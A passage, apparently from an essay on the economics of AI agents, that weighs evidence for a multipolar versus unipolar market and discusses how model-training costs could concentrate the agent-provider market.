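Suppose that steady purchases of this kind have a 60% chance of occurring in a multipolar world and a 20% chance in a unipolar one. Observing them would raise the probability of a multipolar world from 50% to 75%, compared with 54% from internal specialization alone. The unipolar figure is above zero because a dominant company could still buy from small suppliers, though it would be more likely to copy them or take them over.

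All three conditions matter. Parts that work alone but have no outside market are in the same position as subagents. If parts sell separately but have no substitutes, a buyer has reason to acquire their maker.

The same questions apply to the models that the parts are built on. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agent providers that train their own models and those that adapt other companies' models, and they leave open whether providers will have to train their own to succeed. If they must, the high cost of training could leave only a few providers, and the market for agents would become as concentrated as the market for the underlying models. If not, buyers could choose among many specialists, but a change in one developer's prices or terms could affect every specialist that had adapted its model.
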